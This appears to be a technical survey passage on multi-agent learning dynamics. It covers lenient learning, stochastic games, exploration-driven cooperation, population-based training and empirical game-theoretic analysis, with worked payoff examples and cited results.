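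Optimistic updates don't contradict the continuous-time theorem, because they move toward equilibrium only when the steps are finite. In Matching Pennies, the squared distance between the agents' log-odds and the equilibrium shrinks by a factor of about e^(−α/4) over one unit of time, or 1/α rounds, and this factor tends to 1 as α goes to zero. Noise can outweigh such a small effect. The convergence results assume that each agent sees the exact expected payoff of every action. If agents see only the coin their opponent actually played, the noise adds about 2α² to the squared distance in each round, while optimism removes about α²/4 times the squared distance. The two balance only when the policies are far from even, and a smaller step size doesn't help because both terms scale with α².

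The exploration bonus removes about 2αT times the squared distance, so smaller steps help. With T = 0.05 and α = 0.001, a typical deviation in each pair of policies is about 0.035 in probability.

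## Lenient learning in cooperative games

Most of the learning rules described so far respond to an action's average payoff against the other agents' current policies. In a cooperative game, where all agents receive the same reward, this averaging can lead every agent away from the outcome that is best for all of them. The usual example is the Climbing game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998. The table gives the reward both agents receive.

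| Row player's action | Column player plays a | Column player plays b | Column player plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The agents do best when both play *a*. But early in training, each agent's partner tries all three actions about equally often. Against such a partner, the row player averages −6.3 with *a*, −5.7 with *b* and 1.7 with *c*. The column player also does best with *c*, so both drift towards it. Once the column player mostly plays *c*, the row player can earn 6 instead of 5 by switching to *b*. The column player then switches to *b* as well, and both earn 7. They stay there, because an agent gets −30 if it plays *a* when its partner plays *b*.

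Wiegand named this problem relative overgeneralization in 2004. An agent prefers an action that does fairly well with many partner actions to one that does very well with the right partner action. Wiegand was studying cooperative coevolution, in which separate populations evolve the parts of a joint solution. Vo and Luke (2009), in *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, describe the model behind this result, in which each type's fitness is its average reward with the other population, and its share of its own population follows a discrete-time version of the replicator equation.

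Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, note that the problem needs at least three actions per agent. Two are not enough when both agents start by choosing at random. Let the shared rewards be A if both play the first action, D if both play the second, and B and C for the two mismatches. The row player prefers the second action if A + B < C + D, and the column player prefers it if A + C < B + D. Adding the two conditions gives A < D, so averaging can't lead both agents to the worse match. In the Stag Hunt, it can do so with only two actions because the rewards are not shared and a mismatch hurts only the stag hunter.

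### Learning from the best of several rewards

A lenient learner collects several rewards for an action and learns only from the highest. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, argue that low rewards are weak evidence of an action's value early in training, when teammates are still exploring. The next table shows how the row player in the Climbing game values each action when it learns from the highest of k rewards and its partner chooses actions uniformly at random.

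| k | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 4.3 |

With three or more rewards, a has the highest value for the row player, and the same is true for the column player.

Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, added leniency to the replicator equations. The equations keep their form, but a new value replaces each action's expected payoff:

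uᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · yⱼ · [P(≤)ᵏ − P(<)ᵏ] / P(=).

Here aᵢⱼ is the payoff of action i when the partner plays j, and yⱼ is the probability that the partner plays j. P(≤), P(<) and P(=) are the probabilities that the partner picks an action that gives i a payoff of at most, less than, or exactly aᵢⱼ. P(≤)ᵏ is the probability that none of the k rewards exceeds aᵢⱼ. Subtracting P(<)ᵏ, the probability that all of them are less than aᵢⱼ, leaves the probability that the highest reward is exactly aᵢⱼ. The factor yⱼ/P(=) divides this probability among partner actions that give the same payoff. The sum is therefore the expected maximum of k rewards, and with k = 1 it is the average reward.

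### Larger basins in the Stag Hunt

If the partner hunts stag with probability y, all k of a stag hunter's rewards are 1 with probability (1 − y)ᵏ. Otherwise the highest is 4. Hunting stag is therefore worth

4 − 3(1 − y)ᵏ,

while hunting hare is always worth 3. An agent prefers stag when y is above 1 − 3^(−1/k). The table shows how this threshold affects two lenient agents who follow the replicator equations.

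| k | Threshold for preferring stag | Lowest start for the partner if one agent starts at 0.9 | Share of starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 86% |

Slowly reducing exploration leads ordinary softmax Q-learners to hare, but it leads lenient learners with k = 2 to stag, because stag is then worth 3.25 against a partner who chooses at random.

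Leniency changes the dynamics much less in the other two games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting yields 2 − (1 − y)ᵏ more than cooperating, where y is the partner's probability of cooperating. This is at least 1 for every k, so lenient agents still learn to defect. In Matching Pennies, lenient agents still cycle around the point where both players choose each action half the time.

Panait, Tuyls and Luke also proved a convergence theorem for cooperative coevolution. The theorem assumes a unique best joint outcome, two infinite populations, and tournament selection, in which the fittest of a few randomly drawn individuals reproduces. For any ε above zero, the populations converge to the best outcome with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of draws k is large enough. Infinite populations change deterministically, so the probability refers to the random starting shares. Similarly,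 in the Stag Hunt under the replicator equations, the threshold falls roughly as 1.1/k, so the region that leads to hare shrinks towards zero as k grows. Vo and Luke restate the theorem and extend it to any number of populations.

Despite the theorem, a large k may be impractical, because an agent that uses five rewards per update needs five times as many rounds for the same number of updates. Panait and colleagues also concluded from their equations that the choice of algorithm matters little compared with the level of leniency, but experiments with Q-learning complicate that claim.

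### Lenient Q-learning

Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls (2011), in *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning*, compared the lenient equations with learners in the Stag Hunt, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary Q-learning with leniency deviated far from the equations, and its path depended on whether the initial values were low, neutral or high. Their lenient frequency-adjusted Q-learning (LFAQ), which corrects for outdated value estimates of rarely chosen actions, followed the equations in all three cases. With leniency, more starting points led to stag. Bloembergen (2015), in *Multi-agent learning dynamics*, reports that leniency also improved coordination when agents on a network played the Stag Hunt.

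A lenient learner can also lead an ordinary one to hunt stag. Suppose both start with a 0.5 probability of hunting stag and the lenient agent uses k = 5. Under the replicator equations, the ordinary agent's probability at first falls to about 0.45, while the lenient agent values stag at about 3.9 and quickly moves towards it. Once the lenient agent hunts stag more than two thirds of the time, stag becomes the better choice for the ordinary agent too. With one lenient and one ordinary agent, about 61 percent of starting points lead to stag, compared with 26 percent for two ordinary agents.

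When agents disagree about the best outcome, leniency makes an agent hold out for the one it prefers. Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls tested this in the Battle of the Sexes, where both agents want to match but each prefers a different match. An agent gets 1 for its preferred match, 0.5 for the other and 0 for a mismatch. An ordinary learner favours its preferred action if its partner plays that action more than a third of the time. For a lenient learner with k = 5, the threshold is about 13 percent of the time. In the experiments, lenient learners had a clear advantage over ordinary ones.

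In a 2006 study by Sullivan and colleagues, cited by Wei and Luke, lenient learners easily found the best equilibrium with each other but struggled with partners that used other algorithms. The Climbing game suggests one possible reason. An ordinary column player facing a random partner earns on average 10 points less with a than with c, so it may abandon a before a lenient partner has settled on it. In the Stag Hunt, the corresponding difference is only half a point.

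### Lucky rewards and unreliable partners

A learner that sees only its own rewards can't tell whether a high reward came from a well-matched partner or from luck. Suppose that in the Climbing game, the reward when both agents play b is 14 or 0 with equal chance, instead of always 7. The average is the same, but a very lenient agent now values b at nearly 14 when its partner plays b, which is more than the 11 it can get from a.

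A lenient learner also forgives a partner who will never improve. If the partner never changes from hunting stag 30 percent of the time, a learner with k = 5 values stag at 3.5 and keeps hunting it, even though hunting stag earns an average of 1.9 per round and hunting hare would earn 3.

One remedy is to reduce leniency during training. In an experiment by Panait, Sullivan and Luke, two agents each had 1,024 actions, and the rewards formed a wide peak of height 950 and a narrow peak of height 1,050. Every method was limited to 17,600 reward evaluations. Judging each action with one partner action gave an average final reward of 960, and judging it by its best reward with nine partner actions gave 1,042. The best result, 1,047, came from using ten partner actions in the first five rounds of evaluation and two after that.

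Wei and Luke's algorithm, LMRL2, reduces leniency separately for each action. It always learns from a reward that is at least as high as the action's current value. It learns from a lower reward only with probability

1 − e^(−1/(θT)),

where T is the action's temperature and θ is a constant that the designer chooses. The temperature starts at 50 and falls by 0.5 percent each time the agent plays the action. With θ = 1, the agent accepts 2 percent of low rewards at first and 95 percent after 1,000 plays, by which time it is almost an ordinary Q-learner.

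Wei and Luke ran 10,000 trials of each method on the Climbing game and on two versions with the same average rewards but added noise. They tuned each method separately for each game. The table gives the number of trials that ended with the best joint action.

| Method | No noise | Some rewards noisy | All rewards noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,820 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,821 | 3,874 |
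| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 7,454 | 2,558 |
| SOoN | 10,000 | 9,995 | 8,723 |
| LMRL2 | 9,999 | 9,930 | 9,016 |

Distributed Q-learning never lowers a value, so one lucky reward can leave an action permanently overvalued. Hysteretic Q-learning lowers values with a smaller step size than it uses to raise them. If the smaller step is a tenth of the larger, the value of hunting stag settles above that of hunting hare whenever the partner hunts stag more than a sixth of the time. But this optimism never fades, so noisy rewards bias its values upward. SOoN combines an optimistic value with an average one, and it succeeds almost as often as LMRL2 when all rewards are noisy.

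LMRL2 needed a different θ for each version: ten million without noise, 1,000 with some noise and 10 with noise everywhere. With these settings, an agent starts accepting most low rewards for an action after playing it roughly 4,000, 2,200 and 1,200 times, respectively. The designer therefore has to know how noisy the game is or find out by tuning. If the initial values are higher than any possible reward, a lenient learner at first ignores almost everything it experiences. In the Climbing game, LMRL2's success rate dropped quickly when the initial values rose above 10.

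Exploration can also undo a good result after leniency has faded. If both agents have settled on a and one of them tries b, the reward is −30. With a step size of 0.1, this single reward lowers the other agent's value for a from 11 to 6.9. A few such accidents can drive both agents back to a safer action. Wei and Luke call this optimal policy destruction. To avoid it, LMRL2 stops exploring once the average temperature of its actions falls below 2. With three equally used actions, this happens after about 640 plays of each, when the agent is still very lenient under the Climbing game's settings.

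### Leniency in deep networks

Deep Q-networks, which estimate action values with a neural network, usually train on stored experience. This makes the partner problem worse, because a stored reward may come from a policy that the partner has since abandoned. *Lenient multi-agent deep reinforcement learning* (Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) adapts leniency to this setting. Each state-action pair has its own temperature, which falls during training and determines how often the network ignores stored experience that would lower the pair's estimated value.

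In tests where two agents had to transport an object together and the rewards were random, lenient networks were more likely to reach the best policy than hysteretic ones. They also did better than a modified hysteretic version that learned from average rewards near the end of each episode.

However, leniency deals with only one kind of outdated experience. It filters out low rewards from when the partner was still exploring, but a network that applies every upward update will also keep learning from old successes that the partner's current policy no longer makes possible.

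## Games with states, memory and sequential moves

In every game so far, the agents have faced the same payoff table each round, whatever they did before. In a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, their actions also affect which state comes next, and each state has its own payoff table. A policy therefore specifies action probabilities for each state.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* studies an example with two agents and two states. In the prosperous state, the agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 5. They stay in this state if both cooperate and move to the degraded state if either defects. In the degraded state, both receive a payoff of 0 whatever they do, and they return to the prosperous state with probability 0.05 per round.

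Within one round, defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. To include later rounds, let V(s) be the value of state s, the expected sum of rewards from there if everyone keeps their current policies, with each further round discounted by γ. An action's value is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. If the other agent cooperates with probability y, the gap between cooperating and defecting in the prosperous state is

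g = −1 + γy[V(prosperous) − V(degraded)].

In a single-state game, an agent's gap depends only on the other agents' policies. Here it also depends on the agent's own policy, because the value of staying in the prosperous state depends on what the agent will do there next. With γ = 0.9 and y = 0.9, the gap is 8.2 for an agent who cooperates 90 percent of the time and 2.7 for one who cooperates 10 percent of the time. The earlier derivations calculated an action's fitness from a fixed payoff table, and the proof that regularized learning preserves volume required gaps that don't depend on the agent's own policy.

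### One replicator equation per state

An early approach gave each agent one learning automaton per state. After a state's automaton acts, it waits until the game returns to that state and then learns from the average reward received in the meantime. *Switching Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Vrancx, Tuyls and colleagues, 2008) models these learners with piecewise replicator dynamics. The model divides the policy space into cells, each with its own fixed replicator equation, and switches equations when the policies move into another cell. According to Bloembergen and colleagues, the fixed equation only approximates learning within a cell, and the switches cause jumps that don't occur in real learning.

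Hennes, Tuyls and Rauterberg removed the cells in 2009 with state-coupled replicator dynamics. For each state s and joint action a, their model uses the long-run average reward that an agent would receive if everyone always played a in s and followed their current policies elsewhere:

r̄(s, a) = χₛ r(s, a) + Σₛ′≠ₛ χₛ′ f(s′).

Here χₛ is the fraction of rounds spent in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and f(s′) is the expected reward in another state s′. These averages replace the payoff table, and each state gets its own equation:

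dxᵢ(s)/dt = χₛ xᵢ(s)[fᵢ(s) − f̄(s)].

fᵢ(s) is the expected long-run reward of action i against the others' policies in s, and f̄(s) is its average over the agent's own actions. The factor χₛ, now calculated from everyone's current policies, slows learning in rarely visited states. The model assumes that the game has no state from which it can't leave. Bloembergen and colleagues report that it predicts networks of automata far more precisely than the piecewise model.

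In the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, a defection causes 20 degraded rounds on average, so the immediate reward for any joint action that includes a defection is divided by 21.

| Row player, column player | Row player's immediate reward | Row player's long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| cooperate, cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| cooperate, defect | −1 | −0.05 |
| defect, cooperate | 5 | 0.24 |
| defect, defect | 0 | 0 |

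The long-run averages form a kind of Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is better if the partner cooperates more than about 1 percent of the time. The threshold is low because the equation counts mutual cooperation as if it would last. When both agents cooperate half the time, averaging the table gives 1.05 per round, but they actually earn 0.125. The automata have a similar bias. After mutual cooperation, the next visit to the prosperous state comes immediately, so the automaton records an average reward of 4, even if cooperation ends soon afterwards.

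### The temporal-difference limit

Temporal-difference learning, which includes Q-learning, updates an estimate by comparing it with the latest reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. In *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018) derive equations for three such algorithms.

The agents learn in batches, like the batch Q-learners described earlier, and the derivation makes each batch infinitely long, so that interaction is infinitely faster than learning. If the agents keep visiting every state, averages over experience become exact averages over the current policies and state changes. The derivation also replaces the agents' estimates of future values with the true values. What remains is a rule for the policies alone:

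new xᵢ(s) ∝ xᵢ(s) · exp(αδᵢ(s)/T),

where δᵢ(s) is the average error for action i in state s. For an actor-critic learner, δᵢ(s) is (1 − γ) times the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that values the next state by the action the agent actually takes there, also subtracts T ln xᵢ(s). Q-learning subtracts the same term but values the next state by its best action. The subtracted term is the pull towards even play from softmax exploration, and the actor-critic learner in this model doesn't have it.

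Barfuss and colleagues tested the rules in a two-state Matching Pennies game. The players' roles swap between the states, and the first player's action alone decides whether the state changes. With T = 0.2, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.02, Q-learning and SARSA reached even play after about 600 updates, while the actor-critic learners moved chaotically. With α = 0.8, Q-learning and SARSA cycled. The actor-critic learners stopped at a point where the first player always won, because the second player's probability of the better reply had reached zero. The exact rule can't produce a zero, so numerical rounding must have caused it.

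Rudd-Jones and colleagues object that making algorithms deterministic in this way reduces their performance and their ability to handle large state spaces with neural networks.

### Memory of the last round

If agents remember the last round, its outcome can serve as the state. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma then has four states, one for each pair of actions. The payoff matrix is the same in all four, and the agents' actions in this round determine the next state. The equations of Barfuss and colleagues allow any finite set of states, so they cover this case too.

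An agent with memory can cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after any other outcome, whereas an agent without memory can only choose how often to cooperate. Suppose two agents both follow this conditional policy, with payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. After mutual cooperation, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30, while defecting is worth 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 14 in total after discounting. After any other outcome, the partner will defect whatever the agent does, so defecting is worth 1 more than cooperating. The action the agents already take is therefore worth more in every state, and if their value estimates are accurate, replicator learning in each state brings nearby policies back to this conditional cooperation.

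Always defecting also attracts nearby policies. Suppose both agents cooperate with probability p after mutual cooperation and always defect after anything else. Then p rises if it starts above 0.68 and falls if it starts below. The agents may also lack the experience to learn to cooperate, because after their first defection they return to mutual cooperation only if they explore.

### How exploration changes the outcome

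The 2026 paper on exploration studies actor-critic learners that explore. After each round, the critic moves its estimate for the action just played towards the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. The actor then changes its policy in every state. It favours actions with higher estimated values and adds η times the policy's entropy as a bonus, while a KL penalty keeps the new policy close to the old one. The update is

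new xᵢ(s) ∝ xᵢ(s) · exp(α[Qᵢ(s) − η ln xᵢ(s)]),

where Qᵢ(s) is the critic's estimate and η plays the role of the temperature in softmax Q-learning.

The derivation uses the two-timescale argument for actor-critic methods, with the added assumption that the states settle into their long-run frequencies faster than the critic learns. With the true values in place of the estimates, letting α become small gives

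dxᵢ(s)/dt = xᵢ(s)[Qᵢ(s) − V(s)] − η xᵢ(s)[ln xᵢ(s) − Σⱼ xⱼ(s) ln xⱼ(s)].

With two actions, the log-odds z(s) change at rate g(s) − ηz(s). Without exploration (η = 0), they add up all past gaps g(s) with equal weight. Exploration makes a past gap lose most of its influence after about 1/η units of time.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* proves that learning without exploration preserves a weighted volume in the space of log-odds. The weight is the determinant of I − γP, where I is the identity matrix and P contains the probabilities of moving between states under the current policies. This weight compensates for the gaps' dependence on the agents' own policies. With K states, it always lies between (1 − γ)ᴷ and (1 + γ)ᴷ, so a region of starting points can't shrink to a single point. Therefore, as in single-state games, no equilibrium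 that uses every action in every state can attract all nearby policies.

Exploration removes this obstacle. An equilibrium attracts nearby policies exponentially fast if and only if η exceeds the largest rate at which a small deviation would grow under the gaps alone. This rate is the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the matrix of the gaps' derivatives.

#### Matching Pennies

The paper's first test is another two-state version of Matching Pennies. Without exploration, the policies follow closed loops in each state when the discount factor γ is 0 and more intricate paths when it is 0.5. At γ = 0.95 they are chaotic, and three starting points that differ by only 0.001 in each probability lead to widely separated paths. Simulated agents with a critic step size of 0.01 and an actor step size of 0.0000001 stay close to the paths the equations predict when γ is 0 or 0.5, but at γ = 0.95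 they do so only at first.

With η = 0.1, nearby paths converge at every discount factor tested, and at γ = 0.95 all ten sampled starting policies lead to even play. Both states have the same value at even play, so the gaps by themselves only rotate small deviations. Any positive η therefore makes even play locally stable in this game, but convergence from distant policies is not guaranteed.

#### Cooperation with a changing environment

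The second test is the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma. Without exploration, two agents who share a policy move towards cooperation if their probability x of cooperating satisfies

x² > (1 + 0.05γ)/(5γ).

The threshold is 48 percent at γ = 0.9 and 64 percent at γ = 0.5. It is much higher than in the state-coupled model because the value of staying prosperous now depends on how likely the agents are to keep cooperating.

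The paper plots the dynamics at γ = 0.9 for four values of η. Solving g = ηz gives the cooperation levels at the stable rest points.

| η | Cooperation in the prosperous state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% or almost 100% |
| 1.5 | almost 100% |
| 3 | 52% or almost 100% |
| 5.5 | 51% |

At η = 0.5, only about half of the starting policies lead to cooperation. As η rises, the low-cooperation rest point moves towards the unstable rest point that separates the two outcomes, and both vanish when they meet at η ≈ 0.89. Between η ≈ 0.89 and η ≈ 1.96, every starting policy that uses both actions leads to nearly full cooperation. Above that range, exploration starts to undermine cooperation by creating a rest point near even play, and the highly cooperative rest point disappears as η rises further.

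Exploration helps here because it pulls defectors towards even play, which is just above the 48 percent threshold. Once they pass the threshold, future rewards move them further towards cooperation. At γ = 0.5, the threshold is above even play, so a rest point below 50 percent cooperation remains however much the agents explore.

The paper compares its equations with simulated agents only in Matching Pennies without exploration. Its derivation assumes that the critic adjusts much faster than the policy, which is harder to satisfy in the cooperative result. At η = 1.5, agents at the cooperative rest point defect about once in 8 million rounds, so with the step sizes from the Matching Pennies simulations, the critic's estimate for defecting would adjust about 120 times more slowly than the policy. Incremental Q-learners with such outdated estimates can cooperate for millions of rounds before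 cooperation collapses, so the predicted cooperation needs testing with agents that learn from samples.

### Sequential moves and hidden information

In a card game, players move in turn without seeing each other's cards. A complete plan specifies an action for every situation a player can distinguish. In Kuhn poker, one of the games used to test NeuRD, each player has six such situations with two actions each, so each player has 64 possible plans. The sequence form instead lists a player's own moves along each path through the game, and needs only 12 sequences per player besides the empty one.

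Researchers have also written the replicator equation in this form. Bloembergen and colleagues report a result by Panozzo, Gatti and Restelli that selection is realization equivalent in the two forms, meaning that each path of play has the same probability in both. The exploration term does not have the same equivalence, because even play depends on how the options are listed. Suppose a player can stop, or continue and then choose left or right. The player stops a third of the time if probability is spread evenly over the three distinct plans, but half the time if it is spread evenly at each decision.

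### Continuous actions

When an action is a number, such as a bid, a policy is a probability density p(x) over the possible values. In the replicator equation for densities, p(x) grows at a rate equal to the expected payoff of x minus the average payoff. Some versions add mutation to nearby actions. Bloembergen and colleagues report that even a small mutation rate can greatly change the outcome, and that the type of mutation also matters.

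Galstyan derived the equation for softmax Q-learners:

∂p(x)/∂t = p(x)[r(x) − r̄] − T p(x)[ln p(x) − ∫ p(u) ln p(u) du].

Here r(x) is the expected payoff of action x against the others' current policies, and r̄ is the average of r under p. At a rest point where the agent uses all actions, p(x) is proportional to e^(r(x)/T), which is the continuous version of a softmax response.

In one of Galstyan's examples, an agent's payoff has the form axy + bx, where x is its own action and y is its partner's, both between 0 and 1. With a = 3, b = −2 and a constant 3 added to every payoff, this is a Stag Hunt in which each agent chooses how much effort to put into hunting stag. Full effort and no effort earn the same payoffs as stag and hare in the original game.

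At T = 0.05, two agents with the same policy settle at an average effort of either 0.03 or 0.94, depending on where they start. Above T ≈ 0.085, only the low-effort outcome remains, whereas the stag equilibrium in the two-action game persists up to T ≈ 0.32. An effort slightly below 1 earns almost as much as full effort, so exploring agents spread their choices over many such values. This lowers their average effort, which reduces their partner's reward for hunting stag.

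## Population-based training and games between trained agents

In the games described so far, selection acts on individual actions. It can also act on whole agents, each of which has already learned a complete policy. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced a method that trains many neural networks at once and keeps replacing weak ones with altered copies of strong ones. In a common version, population-based training (PBT) repeats these steps:

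1. Each network trains by gradient descent with its own hyperparameters, the settings that training doesn't adjust by itself, such as the learning rate.
2. After a few million steps, the algorithm ranks the networks by their recent scores.
3. Each network in the bottom 20 percent receives the weights and settings of a random network in the top 20 percent.
4. The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, and training continues.

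On 15 tasks in the 3D environment DeepMind Lab, the best of 40 networks averaged 106 percent of human performance with PBT and 93 percent with random search, which trains the same number of networks without copying. Copying only the weights or only the settings worked worse than copying both.

### The copy step as selection

Let xᵢ be the share of networks of type i, such as those with a particular learning rate. Let tᵢ be the type's share of the top fifth and bᵢ its share of the bottom fifth. If mᵢⱼ is the probability that perturbing a copy of type j produces type i, one round of copying changes xᵢ on average by

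Δxᵢ = 0.2(Σⱼ mᵢⱼtⱼ − bᵢ).

The shares tⱼ and bᵢ represent selection and the probabilities mᵢⱼ represent mutation. As in the replicator equation, successful types spread, but in PBT only ranks matter. Suppose 20 percent of networks score 10, 60 percent score 6 and 20 percent score 0. The average is 5.6, so the middle group would grow under the replicator equation. Under PBT without mutation, the middle group keeps its share in the first round while the best group replaces the worst. If training doesn't change the scores, the best group takes over the population after four rounds. The same would happen with scores of 6.01, 6 and 5.99.

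Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, derive a replicator equation from a version of PBT with smoother selection. On average once per unit of time, each network gives way to a copy of some network j, chosen with probability proportional to e^(Fⱼ), where Fⱼ is that network's fitness. Without mutation, the shares then follow

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [e^(Fᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼe^(Fⱼ) − 1].

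When selection is weak, e^F is close to 1 + F, and the bracket becomes Fᵢ minus the average fitness. Small mutations add a diffusion term that spreads the population over neighbouring settings.

The derivation also requires a very large population and enough training between copying steps for the weights to reach a statistical equilibrium that depends only on the settings. Borghi and colleagues prove the large-population limit under conditions on the loss, the fitness and the training noise. They leave a rigorous treatment of rank-based selection to future work.

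In PBT, a copied network inherits everything its parent has learned, which biologists call Lamarckian inheritance. This is one of PBT's main features, but the assumption of long training removes it. In the limit, it makes no difference whose weights a network inherits, because training soon erases the effect. The DeepMind Lab results show that it does matter in practice.

*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) models small robots that learn from each other. When two robots meet, the one with the higher reward is more likely to become the teacher, and the Fermi rule gives the probability. The other robot copies the teacher's policy and the memory used to calculate the teacher's reward, so its reward immediately matches its new policy. The resulting equation for the distribution of policies is closely related to the replicator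 equation. The finite-population counterpart is the Moran process, in which a copy of one member replaces another at each step.

Selection needs variation to work on. If hᵢ is the value of a setting for type i, multiplying the replicator equation by hᵢ and summing over types gives

d(average h)/dt = Σᵢ xᵢhᵢ(Fᵢ − F̄),

where F̄ is the average fitness. The right-hand side is the covariance between the setting and fitness. It becomes zero when all networks have the same setting, even if a different setting would be much better.

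### Short-term gains and lost diversity

PBT selects networks for their current scores, but its users usually care about the score at the end of training. These goals can conflict when PBT sets the learning rate, because lowering it often improves a network's score immediately, while keeping it high for longer can lead to better weights. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) found that PBT lowered the learning rate too early on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. Networks trained with PBT's schedules averaged 71.7 percent accuracy, compared with 76.6 percent for a schedule tuned by hand. The paper's modified method, which evaluates part of the population by how fast performance improves, reached 76.5 percent.

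Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, link this problem to how often selection takes place. They trained 32 agents on five simulated robot tasks, with selection every million steps. On a walking task, PBT scored 3,822 after 50 million steps and 3,870 after a billion, while random search rose from 3,309 to 7,005. Random search finished ahead on four of the five tasks. Four subpopulations that exchanged agents and used selection every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps, respectively, did better than both methods on all five tasks and scored 9,545 on the walking task.

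Part of the problem is that repeated copying reduces diversity even when it selects nothing useful. Suppose the scores of 32 agents are pure noise, and each of the eight lowest-scoring agents copies a random one of the eight highest. After about 85 rounds on average, all 32 agents descend from a single ancestor, and a run of a billion steps has 1,000 rounds. In a test where all agents had the same fixed settings, Doulazmi and colleagues found that PBT could still fall behind agents that trained independently. But copying weights helped on some tasks, because it spread the results of lucky exploration.

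### Evolution strategies estimate a gradient

Borghi and colleagues group PBT with evolution strategies, but the two work differently. An evolution strategy keeps one set of parameters θ. In each round it creates n copies with random perturbations εₖ, drawn from a standard normal distribution and scaled by σ, and measures the score F of each copy. It then updates

θ ← θ + (α/nσ) Σₖ F(θ + σεₖ)εₖ

and discards the copies. If the score rises with slope s in a single parameter, the average of F(θ + σε)ε is sσ, and dividing by σ gives s. The method is therefore gradient ascent on the score averaged over perturbations, and no lineage survives from one round to the next. If changing a parameter in either direction improves the score equally, the two effects cancel on average and θ stays where it is. A population with persisting lineages can keep both variants, at least for a while.

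Researchers now use both approaches with language models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned every parameter of multi-billion-parameter models by estimating gradients in this way. Borghi and colleagues also cite Akiba and colleagues (2025), who combined existing models using learned recombination rules. A merged model has more than one parent, which neither PBT's copy step nor the replicator equation allows.

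### Games between trained agents

When agents play each other, their fitness depends on who else is in the population. An empirical game describes this dependence with a payoff table whose strategies are whole trained agents. Each entry is an average over repeated simulation runs (*Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, 2025). Garrido-Merchán calls such a table "a normal-form game made of checkpoints", where checkpoints are copies of agents saved during training. The approach is older than deep reinforcement learning. Researchers used it in the early 2000s to study bidding strategies in simulated markets (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, 2024).

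The replicator equation can then predict how the shares of the agents would change if the more successful ones spread. It treats each agent as fixed, so it leaves out anything the agents would learn along the way. Suppose three agents have these win rates:

| Agent | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 50% |

A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If all three start with equal shares, A spreads first because it wins 57 percent of its games on average. C then gains share from A, B from C, and A from B again. The shares follow a closed loop around the equilibrium, where A makes up one third of the population, B one sixth and C one half. C has the largest equilibrium share even though it wins only 47 percent of its games against an even mix of opponents.

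Similar cycles appear in games that people play. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) studied a game in which players divide 100 units among five battlefields. The even split (20, 20, 20, 20, 20) loses three battlefields to (1, 32, 33, 1, 33), which loses three to (10, 10, 35, 35, 10), which loses three to the even split. The replicator dynamics for these strategies cycle around a mixed equilibrium.

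### Measurement error and missing agents

Random error in the measured win rates can change the predicted outcome completely. C's true win rate against A is 60 percent, but if they play only 25 games, A has a 15 percent chance of winning more than C. The table then shows A beating both other agents, and the replicator equation predicts that A takes over. With 100 games, A's chance of winning at least half is still almost 3 percent. Smaller errors shift the equilibrium. If C's measured win rate against A is 55 percent instead of 60, B's equilibrium share falls from 17 to 9 percent.

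Playing more games can't correct for an agent missing from the table. Without C, the same equation predicts that A takes over, however precisely we measure its win rate against B. An agent that beat A, B and C would take over if we added it. An equilibrium of an empirical game therefore shows only that no player can gain by switching to another agent in the table. Wellman and colleagues add that the simulator may itself only approximate the situation researchers want to understand.

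### Policy-space response oracles

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, search for missing agents systematically. The method starts with one or more agents and repeats three steps:

1. Measure the payoffs between all current agents.
2. Solve the resulting game, for example by finding a Nash equilibrium, to obtain a probability for each agent.
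3. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with these probabilities, and add it to the table.

The method can stop when a new agent no longer gains anything against the solution. Lanctot and colleagues also used a version of the replicator dynamics as a solver that gives every agent a minimum probability so that none disappears.

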